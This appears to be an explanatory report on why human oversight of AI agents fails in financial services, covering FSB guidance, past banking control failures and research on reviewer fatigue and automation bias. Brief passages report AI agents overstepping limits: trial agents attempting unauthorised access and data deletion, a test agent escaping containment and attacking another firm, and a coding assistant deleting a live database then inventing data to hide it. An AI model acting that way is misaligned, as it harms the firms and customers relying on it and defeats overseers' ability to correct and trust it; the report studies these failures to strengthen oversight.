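# How human oversight of AI agents fails in financial services, and what is proposed to prevent it

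## What do AI agents do in finance, and what are their human overseers for?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms are giving agents work that clerks, analysts and traders used to do by hand, such as assembling loan files, investigating suspicious transactions, writing fraud rules and preparing payments. A common safeguard is human oversight, in which a person approves what the agent proposes, watches it and can stop it, or takes over when it breaks down. Oversight protects a firm and its customers only if the person can do what the firm is relying on them to do.

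Financial authorities have begun to write guidance on overseeing AI agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a consultation draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. In the June draft, the FSB warned that once a firm runs many agents, people cannot practically watch the agents' decisions in real time, and an agent may then depart from the firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in.

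### What makes a system an agent

A tool is any outside function an agent can call, such as a database query, an email service or a payment interface. A permission is the technical right to use a given tool or data source. The model does the planning, but the agent's permissions determine how much damage a bad plan can do. An agent that can only read supplier records may mislead the person who relies on its summary, but if it can also use the payment interface, it can send money to the wrong account.

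Older systems in finance mostly did one thing. A scoring model, for example, takes inputs and returns a number or a category. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes a large regional bank whose machine-learning models raise an alert when a small business shows early signs of cash-flow trouble. In 2022, the bank identified over 95% of the small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The models only raised the alerts, and the bank then approached the borrowers to discuss new repayment schedules or credit terms. An agent with the same assignment might go on to pull the borrower's account history, draft a new schedule, email it to the borrower and change the credit limit, choosing each step based on the one before.

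A plain chatbot returns text to the user. It becomes harder to distinguish from an agent once a bank connects it to other systems so that it can handle payments and loan requests, a use the FSB's draft also mentions. A chatbot of that kind has tools, and if it works through several steps to complete a request, it is an agent, whatever the bank calls it. The list of a product's permissions is a much better guide than its name to whether it is an agent.

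Several banks have built conventional models that approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. Such a model can make the final decision on an application, but it is not an agent, because it makes a single prediction and calls no tools. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps in pursuit of a goal and, as the Financial Stability Board points out, can go wrong at any of them. A reviewer who sees only the finished product has one chance to notice a mistake the agent made much earlier, and that product may look fine.

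### Four levels of authority

A firm can let an agent assist, recommend, act with approval or act autonomously. Hypothetical cases from lending, trading and anti-money-laundering (AML) work, where staff investigate alerts about suspicious transactions, show how these four levels of autonomy differ.

| Authority | Lending | AML work | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Extracts figures from a company's accounts for a loan officer | Gathers a customer's transactions for an investigator | Compares hedging strategies for a trader |
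| Recommend | Proposes a loan decision; the officer decides and enters it | Proposes closing an alert; the investigator decides and closes it | Proposes an order; the trader decides and places it |
| Act with approval | Prepares a higher credit limit and applies it once the officer approves | Drafts a report to the authorities and files it once the investigator approves | Prepares an order and sends it to the market once the trader approves |
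| Act autonomously | Raises credit limits within a set range | Closes alerts that meet set conditions | Places hedging orders within set limits |

A person has the final say both when an agent recommends an order and when it acts with approval. But a trader who acts on a recommendation has to enter the order herself, so she must at least handle its details, whereas one click can release an order that the agent has already filled in. Systems are built this way to save effort, but this also removes a step at which someone might have looked at the details.

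The level of autonomy applies to each action, not to the agent as a whole. One agent might read invoices without approval, need approval to pay them, and have no permission to change a supplier's bank details.

AI agents need checking even when they have little authority. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses an "AI Approver Assistant" for small-business credit. The assistant extracts data from financial documents, drafts the written case for the loan and helps to detect risks. The bank's credit approvers use the result and make the decision. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. In all the test cases, the system matched manual review at finding inconsistent data and possible fraud. But its accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%", so nearly one item in five could be wrong,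 and an approver who trusts its figures without checking them may make a bad loan. The approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, but that rating does not measure how many errors they caught.

### Live use and trials in 2026

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI. This total consists of 23% who were scaling up agents or transforming their operations with them and 29% who were running pilots, so more than half of the adopters were still at the trial stage. The figures are cited in *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), a Reuters report from June 2026 carried by TechCentral.

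Even the 23% is hard to interpret, because it counts respondents rather than payments or decisions and does not separate agents that recommend from agents that act. It could include both a firm whose only agent sorts internal documents and a firm whose agent moves customers' money. Figures for AI in general are far higher, but they are no substitute for figures on agents. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites the outlet's own research, in which 95% of large financial services firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in data and technology processes, but many of those tools may have no authority to act.

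The clearest example of an AI agent in use in the FSB's June draft is a fraud agent at a large internationally active bank. The bank's systems already monitored more than 80 million signals a day across transactions, card and online payments and digital banking. Its engineers built the agent in three months to look for new scam patterns in those signals, judge how serious each one is and write a detection rule to intercept it. The bank's fraud analytics team must approve every new rule before it takes effect.

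According to the Financial Stability Board, the agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. This is a good result, although a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from other changes during the year. The result is weaker evidence about oversight, because the case study does not report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected, or how many approved rules went on to block honest customers. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the analysts are improving the agent's work or only approving it.

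An insurer described in the same draft uses AI to prepare preliminary underwriting assessments for about 4,000 requests a month. Each assessment used to take one to three business days and is now ready in about 45 seconds. The underwriting team then reviews it, and reading it properly takes an underwriter as long as before.

Trading has been slower to adopt AI agents than people might expect. Algorithms have long placed orders without a person approving each one, but they are not agents in the sense used here. Large banks and broker-dealers have adopted research agents that compare hedging strategies across several sources of market data, and a trader reads the results. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that firms use generative AI, which produces text and other content, for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that would scan the news, generate trading signals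 and prepare order instructions.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news account of the FSB's final report, describes trials at a large life insurer in which testers manipulated AI agents into trying to access systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files. The trials are evidence of what agents may attempt, not of harm to policyholders.

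Internationally active banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment providers appear to be furthest along in using AI of all kinds. Banks remain more cautious about using it in core financial decisions than in operations and risk management. In most documented live uses, agents have the lower levels of authority, and a person reads or approves their output. However, the FSB chose its case studies to illustrate sound practice, so they are not representative, and firms have little reason to disclose badly supervised agents.

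### The FSB's guidance of October 2026

The final report contains twelve voluntary practices. According to DIGIT, the FSB stresses that they are not binding international standards and that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk. A large bank using AI in a critical function may need stronger safeguards than a small firm with a low-risk use. The June draft also said that adopting the practices does not release a firm from its obligations under local law.

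Four of the practices concern the whole organisation:

1. strategic direction and oversight by senior leadership
2. governance and accountability
3. the inclusion of AI risks in the firm's risk management
4. the ability to adapt as the technology changes

The other eight follow a single AI application through its life:

5. risk assessment
6. technology selection
7. data governance
8. explainability and transparency
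9. performance management
10. human oversight
11. cyber and IT security
12. third-party risk management

Human oversight is a separate item on the list, but it depends on several of the others. A reviewer will struggle to supervise an agent if the firm last assessed the agent's risks before giving it half its tools. A firm that does not maintain its staff's skills will also run short of people who can review agents' work.

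The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between its June draft and its final text in October. It cited responses to the draft, growing interest among financial institutions and the technology's distinct risks, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report. Policymakers had another reason for concern by then. In July, CNA also notes, an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The FSB now says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. It also wants firms to set clear, risk-based escalation triggers, which are preset conditions under which an agent must stop and seek human approval. The June draft already included human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope, so this looks like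 a firmer version of existing advice.

The final report also drops a reference to agents as "synthetic employees". The June draft had listed adapting human resources controls to treat agents this way among the steps firms take as they use more of them. CNA reports that the final version instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals set for them in unexpected ways.

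The old wording had some merit, since an employee has an identity, a defined job and a manager, and an agent arguably needs all three. But managers also assume that employees understand limits nobody has stated. A clerk told to clear a backlog of invoices knows that this doesn't mean paying disputed ones, whereas an agent may treat such a payment as progress towards its goal. A supervisor who watches for the mistakes that people make could miss this one. An agent's job is also less fixed than a job description suggests. PYMNTS quotes the final report's observation that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

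### Forms of oversight, and a thousand payments a day

The Financial Stability Board lists better decisions, prevention of harm and redress for people affected by a decision as purposes of human oversight. Another purpose is continuity, since somebody has to keep the service going if the agent fails. How a firm arranges its oversight depends on which of these it most needs.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, looks up the supplier's bank details and proposes a payment. It proposes 1,000 payments a day, and 10 of them are wrong because, for example, the invoice is a duplicate, the amount does not match the order, or the account number came from a fraudster. One reviewer has eight hours, or 480 minutes, to review all 1,000.

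With a human in the loop, the reviewer must approve each payment before it is sent. The FSB's June draft suggests this form where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving health insurance claims. With a human on the loop, the agent makes payments while the reviewer monitors it, stepping in periodically or when something needs attention, such as a payment about which the system reports low confidence. In what the draft calls "AI-in-the-loop", another AI system screens the payments and raises alerts for the reviewer to respond to. The reviewer then has fewer payments to check but depends on the second system to flag the right ones.

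Under "human-in-command" oversight, someone decides how much autonomy the agent may have and sets its limits, such as a maximum sum or a list of approved suppliers, but does not examine individual payments. The FSB intends this for highly autonomous systems. A kill switch lets a person halt the agent or gradually hand its work back to people. It is useful only if the bank has a fallback process for continuing the service when an agent is switched off or fails. Contestability gives people outside the process a means of appeal. The draft's example is a customer who challenges the refusal of a loan. For supplier payments, contestability is better at catching missed payments than duplicate ones, because a supplier who has been paid twice may not complain.

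A firm can combine these forms, but including a person in one of them does not guarantee that the person will be effective. The June draft lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that weaken it. Under its test, the overseer must have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The Financial Stability Board contrasts this with oversight that exists in name only or that a firm maintains just to meet a formal requirement.

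The reviewer of the supplier payments could fall short on ability, authority and incentive, and a shortfall in any one is enough to let the wrong payments through. If she has to approve all 1,000 payments in 480 minutes, she has 28.8 seconds for each, with no breaks. That may be enough time to compare two amounts on a screen, but hardly enough to open the order, read the correspondence and ring the supplier about a changed account number. This limits her ability to check payments, however skilled she is. Her authority is in doubt if she can hold a payment only after persuading the manager whose department runs the agent. Her incentive to check may be weak, because approving everything without looking would make her right 990 times out of 1,000. If the bank judges her by how fast she empties the queue, careful checking will only count against her.

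More time and a better screen would help this reviewer today, but the arrangement also has to keep working as the agent and the staff change. It can fail in three recurring ways. The first is rubber-stamp approval, where the reviewer passes payments without checking them closely enough to catch the wrong ones. The second is scope creep, where the agent gains access to systems or takes on jobs that nobody assessed when the bank approved it, some of which never appear on the reviewer's screen. The third is deskilling, which leaves the bank with staff who cannot recognise a wrong payment, or prepare the day's payments themselves when the agent is switched off.

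## Where has human checking of financial systems already failed?

Financial firms relied on people to catch errors in automated systems long before they had AI agents. Courts, regulators and journalists have described some failures of this checking in enough detail to show what the people saw on their screens. The four cases below involve a loan payment, a share order, a credit to a customer's account and a software update. Three of them happened at Citigroup, so they are not a cross-section of the industry.

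### The Revlon payment, August 2020

Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders only interest but also repaid the principal. Lake (2025) puts the intended payment at $7.8 million and the actual one at $900 million in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, a Fortune article about a later error.

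Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in New York, established how it happened, and the Second Circuit kept the substance of his findings on appeal in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). To make this interest payment, Citibank's staff had to enter it in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. The diversion required them to set three fields, but they set only one.

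Citibank required three people to handle such a payment: one entered it, a second checked it and a third approved it. All three believed that the field labelled "principal" was enough to hold the principal back. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but some funds were supposed to leave, and the warning did not give the amount.

The reviewers compared the form with their mistaken idea of a correct one, and it matched, so this was not quite a rubber-stamp approval. A fourth reviewer with the same mistaken belief would have approved it too. Another reviewer helps only if they know something the others don't, or if the screen shows the consequence of the entry (here, roughly $900 million going out) as well as the entry itself.

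Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), while fund managers acting for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million. Judge Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep the money, but the appeal court vacated his judgment in September 2022. Citibank ended the dispute that December by settling with all ten lenders, according to Law360's case page for *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*.

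### The London basket trade, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's order. The order form had one field for the value of the basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, gives this account in the *Final Notice* (2024) explaining its fine.

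The trader was the first check on the order. Two monitoring teams were supposed to notice anything that went wrong after the trader submitted it.

The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the basket's total value. But a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus 1, so the field showed minus 58,000,000, the figure someone selling $58 million would expect. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

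A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large UK financial firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which are limits that a trader cannot override. The rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override. One click dismissed all the soft warnings, read or unread. The most useful of them should have shown the value of the whole basket, but because the feed was down, it showed only that the figure could not be found.

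The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A final confirmation box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The false reassurance from the first screen may explain why the trader dismissed the warnings, but it less easily explains the last click, because the confirmation box showed the true figure.

Monitoring also failed to stop the order. The team that normally watched such orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order went in. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and was ringing other desks and searching the newswires for the cause. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The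 trader had found the mistake without help from either team, after seeing a rapidly growing short position in a separate risk system.

By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and within five minutes an index of continental European stocks had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

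Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled every order in the basket, whatever the trader clicked. The bank had also weakened a control that suspended orders in a stock after a sharp price move. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident.

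There had also been earlier warnings about the monitoring. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that in May 2018, staff did not notice that a large sell order had been rejected until after the market's closing auction. Their screen did not rank alerts by size or urgency, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

### The $81 trillion credit, April 2024

In mid-March 2024, a sanctions filter at Citigroup stopped four payments totaling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. Its amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report. The employee had to delete the zeros but did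 not, and the bank credited the account with $81 trillion.

CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* reports that two Citi employees missed the error before it posted. The second was supposed to catch such mistakes but didn't, and the entry went through the next day. A third employee noticed it an hour and a half after it posted, and the bank needed several more hours to reverse it.

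The press reports establish that the normal route had failed and that staff were using an unfamiliar back-up screen that made it easy to make a mistake. Firms rely most heavily on people in situations like this, when people are least practised. It is unclear from the reports what the second employee saw. The screen may have displayed the amount badly, or the employee may not have looked. An outside adviser quoted by Lake suggests gaps in training, poorly set alerts or complacency, but she is inferring this from the outcome.

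No money left the bank, and the customer lost nothing. Citigroup told Fortune that nobody could have executed a payment of that size, that its "detective controls" had promptly found the error, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. This is a fair defence of the bank's safeguards as a whole, but the two-person check still missed an amount larger than the combined value of every company in the S&P 500.

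### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced what followed in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

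The missed eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, without testing the function again. When orders with the reused setting reached that server on 1 August, the server began sending orders to the market and did not stop. The router generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

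Knight did not require a second technician to review the installation, so nobody was responsible for checking it. Once trading began, Knight's staff could monitor the system and intervene, but they did not approve each order before it went out.

The first signs of trouble were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff from about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30. Each named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account's limit was $2 million, but their monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from.

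At that point the staff were paying attention, but they did not know what was wrong and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there as well.

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). By July 2013, it had combined with another trading firm.

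### Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Cases in which an AI agent made the mistake are much harder to confirm. *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* (Damle, 2025), an article in the American Bankers Association's magazine, opens with a breach at a health-technology firm that exposed the records of more than 483,000 patients. Damle blames a semi-autonomous AI agent that moved confidential data into unsecured workflows while trying to streamline operations. He presents the breach as a real event but does not name the firm or give evidence of the agent's role, and the case comes from healthcare rather than finance.

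His other examples also come from outside finance. A coding assistant from the software company Replit reportedly wiped a start-up's live database during a freeze on changes, then invented data to hide the deletion. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger CA$812.02 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Damle doesn't describe a reviewer approving the mistake in either case. His finance examples are hypothetical, such as an agent's error setting off millions in bad trades.

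The life insurer's agents described earlier, one of which tried to delete data files, were in a trial. A well-documented case would have an agent in live use at an identified financial firm, a person responsible for checking it, and a record of what that person saw. None of these examples meets all three criteria, though such a case may still exist.

A lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety, because detailed accounts arrive late. The SEC published its findings on Knight more than 14 months after the event, and the two British regulators took two years to publish theirs on the basket trade. The $81 trillion credit stayed out of the news for ten months, until the Financial Times saw internal documents. With similar delays, a full account of something an agent did in the summer of 2026 might not appear until 2027 or 2028, and an error that cost little and moved no market might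 never become public.

### What case reports can show

The four cases show that three people can approve the same mistake because they share a false belief, that a trader can dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, and that staff can watch losses mount on a screen without knowing what to switch off. It is therefore a mistake to design an approval process on the assumption that these things don't happen.

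The reports don't show how often these failures happen, because they don't give the total number of checks. Judging the London pop-up would require knowing how many times traders had overridden it, how many of those orders were correct, and how often a trader had stopped to cancel a bad one. Reviewers' successes are also rarely reported, so nobody outside Citigroup would have heard about the $81 trillion if the second employee had spotted it.

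The closest thing to a count is an internal Citigroup report, cited by Lake, which listed 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. The drop is encouraging but hard to interpret without the number of transactions. The list also leaves out errors below $1 billion and, because it covers only near misses, any money the bank failed to recover.

Case reports are even less reliable on what would have prevented the failure. The FCA's claim about the missing hard block is nearly certain, since a $444 billion basket exceeds a $4 billion limit. The SEC's suggestion that a simple double-check could have revealed Knight's missed server is plausible, but it assumes that the second technician would have looked properly. At Citibank, two further people looked at the Revlon payment and missed the error. A regulator who studies a failure where nobody checked will tend to recommend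 a check, but cases like Citibank's are a reason to want more than that.

### How agents differ from these older systems

In all four cases the software followed its code and inputs, so investigators could trace the harm to a field, a row of zeros or a server. But an agent may take different steps when it repeats a task, and Damle points out that executives often cannot explain why an agent made a decision. Investigators may then have a log of the agent's actions but no clear reason for the wrong one.

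The London trader knew that the basket should be worth $58 million and still missed the error. Someone approving an order that an agent has worked out from a client's email may not know the right figure unless she reads the email and works it out herself. The errors may also be harder to notice. An employee who glances at $81 trillion might notice it, but a second payment of a genuine $4,800 invoice looks like any other line in the queue.

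AI agents differ from Knight's router less in speed than in the range of actions they can take. The router was already far too fast for the people watching it, but it could only send orders. An agent with several tools can misread a transaction and then act on the misreading in the ledger, in a customer's account and in a report. Damle warns that one error can spread in this way to other agents too. Switching the agent off stops further damage, but staff must still find and undo what it has already done.

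Agents could also have prevented some of these failures. An agent with access to the London trader's instructions could have read all 711 warnings and reported that the basket was more than 7,000 times the intended size, which would have been a far better warning than the pop-up. But the trader would then have depended on the agent to pick the right warning out of the 711. If it had picked the wrong one, the screen would have looked as reassuring as the faulty value field did.

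## Why do reviewers approve actions they should stop?

In the supplier-payments example, the agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, 10 of them wrong, and one reviewer decides whether to approve each one. She may pass a wrong payment because she trusts the agent too much, because she saw its answer before she read the invoice, or because errors are so rare that she has stopped expecting them. Repeated clicking may have worn her out. The screen may show her what the agent planned to do rather than what it did, or she may get into trouble for delaying payments. Several of these causes can operate at once. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others, and little of it comes from finance.

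### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose an agent proposes paying an invoice into a new bank account while the supplier's old account number is still on the screen. The reviewer sees that the numbers differ but approves the payment because she assumes the agent has already dealt with the discrepancy.

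A reviewer may also miss a problem because the agent has not flagged it. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems the aid failed to announce, while people without it missed 3%. These figures appear in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an online article about AI agents.

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, complicates this picture. It involved 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and the centre published a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025.

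The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier played a game for real money. Each received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to repay. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would repay well. A "generic" model, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model did not use gender or nationality.

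Each banking professional then chose which applicant to lend to from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid. Human resources professionals made similar choices about whom to hire for an arithmetic task. The researchers randomly gave about a third of the participants the fair model's recommendations, a third the generic model's, and a third no AI.

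The participants did not defer to the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it, and those who had AI earned no more than those who didn't. EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the centre that ran the study, wrote that the participants had "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

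But the advice still affected whom participants chose, even though they overrode it very often. They tended to favour women when they worked without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic model. They followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The result applies only partly to the payments reviewer. The agent has already filled in the payment, and she can approve it with one click, whereas the participants had to choose between two people, which takes some thought whichever they pick. The participants also made only 12 choices each, too few to tire them much, and had only a few euros at stake. The experiment is good evidence that professionals do not always defer to a machine, but much weaker evidence about what they do at the end of a long queue,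 when agreeing is the easiest thing to do.

### Anchoring on the agent's answer

Anchoring occurs when the first answer someone sees biases their own judgement towards it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier research, notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

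For example, suppose an agent proposes paying a supplier $4,800, and the reviewer opens the invoice to check. She looks for $4,800, finds it, and approves the payment. But the original order was for $4,080, and the supplier swapped two digits when typing the invoice. If she had read the order first and worked out what the bank owed, the proposed payment would have looked wrong at once. Because she saw the agent's figure first, she only checked that the invoice matched it.

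Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't require a reviewer to trust the agent. A sceptical reviewer may open every invoice and still look only for evidence about the figure in front of her. That would fit the lending experiment, where participants often rejected the AI's advice but moved towards its preferences. But the experiment didn't test anchoring. Everyone who had AI saw its grades alongside the applicants' details, so the researchers couldn't compare people who saw the recommendation first with people who saw it last. The grades may simply have been extra information.

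Agents may make anchoring worse because they can supply reasons along with an answer. A message such as "amount matches invoice, supplier approved, payment due today" gives the reviewer three things to confirm. If all three are true, she may feel she has checked the payment thoroughly. But she could confirm all three without finding out that the bank paid the same invoice last week.

### Rare errors

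Only one in a hundred of the agent's proposals is wrong, so the reviewer can approve dozens in a row without finding an error. People are bad at watching for something so rare. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, participants watched a display for infrequent signals, and their detection rate fell steeply within the first 30 minutes, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*.

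The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a related effect in visual search, using tasks similar to looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People missed a target much more often when it was rare than when it was common. After many searches that turn up nothing, they seem to become more willing to decide that nothing is there, and may stop looking sooner. The rarity of the target therefore matters as well as time on the job.

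Reviewing a payment is probably harder than searching baggage X-rays, because a fraudster's account number looks just like a supplier's, while a knife in a suitcase is recognizable once someone notices it. The reviewer has to compare the account number with a record elsewhere. However, that check can settle the question, whereas a blurred X-ray may remain ambiguous.

The rarity of errors also makes it hard to judge how much a better agent would help. Suppose the reviewer catches 6 of the 10 wrong payments, so 4 go out. The bank then installs an agent that makes only 5 errors a day. If the reviewer now expects so little trouble that she catches only 1 of them, 4 wrong payments still go out. These catch rates are invented, and in practice the better agent might well reduce losses, but the bank cannot assume that her catch rate will stay the same.

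*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report published by the research institute Data & Society, makes the same point about agents in general. It argues that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and does not measure how quickly detection of failures falls as an agent improves.

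### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many similar requests for approval. Each time the reviewer clicks "approve" and nothing bad happens, the click becomes more of a habit. By the 600th payment, she may click before she has finished reading. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default, it has asked users for permission before running commands or editing files. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a test of how well people handle these requests, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through tasks in isolated environments, and during each session it secretly replaced a routine request with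 a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) blocked it.

About 17% of testers blocked the dangerous command near the start of a session, compared with 5% after more than 50 requests. The payments reviewer, who has 28.8 seconds per payment, would pass her 50th request in 24 minutes. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers let the command through even near the start. More breaks might have brought the blocking rate back to 17%, which is still far too low for a safeguard.

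There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The testers worked in environments isolated from anything valuable, so some may have approved a dangerous command because they thought it could do no harm. People who had answered more than 50 requests may have been doing different tasks from those who had answered only a few. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it released the figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default.

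Approval rates are also high in ordinary use. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of individual requests, according to the same article. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an earlier figure of 93%. These rates alone don't show that users are rubber-stamping, because we would also need to know how many of the requests should have been refused. A perfect reviewer of the supplier payments would approve 99% of them, because 99% are correct.

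How users avoid the requests is more telling. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to let some commands run without approval, and 62% of users had at least once bypassed the requests or ticked a box telling the agent not to ask again. Many of these choices were surely sensible, since nobody needs to approve the same harmless command repeatedly. But some of the rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

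Anthropic published a larger study of its users' behaviour in February 2026. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Fatigue may not explain the whole increase. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that the product asks for approval by default, so some users may be changing that setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

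The same users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, with the interruption rate rising from 5% among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. They seem to have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). This may be better or worse oversight than clicking through hundreds of requests. The interruption rate does not show whether users stepped in at the right moments, or how many serious errors they let through in between.

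*Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study cited in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, covered more than 11,000 reviews of finished code written by AI agents. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval fatigue could explain this, but so could better code from the agents or reviewers learning which parts they could safely skip.

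Nearly all of these field data come from software development, and they may not transfer to finance. A programmer often reviews changes to her own project, can test them, and can usually restore an earlier version. She can also turn off the approval requests when they annoy her. The payments reviewer probably can't change the approval settings, and she has stronger reasons to be careful because she is handling the bank's money and may be unable to recover a payment once it has gone. But her work is also more repetitive, and she can't run a payment in a test environment first, so it is hard to say whether she would do better or worse than the programmers.

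### Reviewing a plan instead of what the agent did

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan is short and describes the work in terms the user understands, so it is easier to judge than a line of code. That seems like a good reason to have users review plans, but the higher rejection rate does not prove that people catch more errors in plans, because a user may reject a plan when she wants the work done another way.

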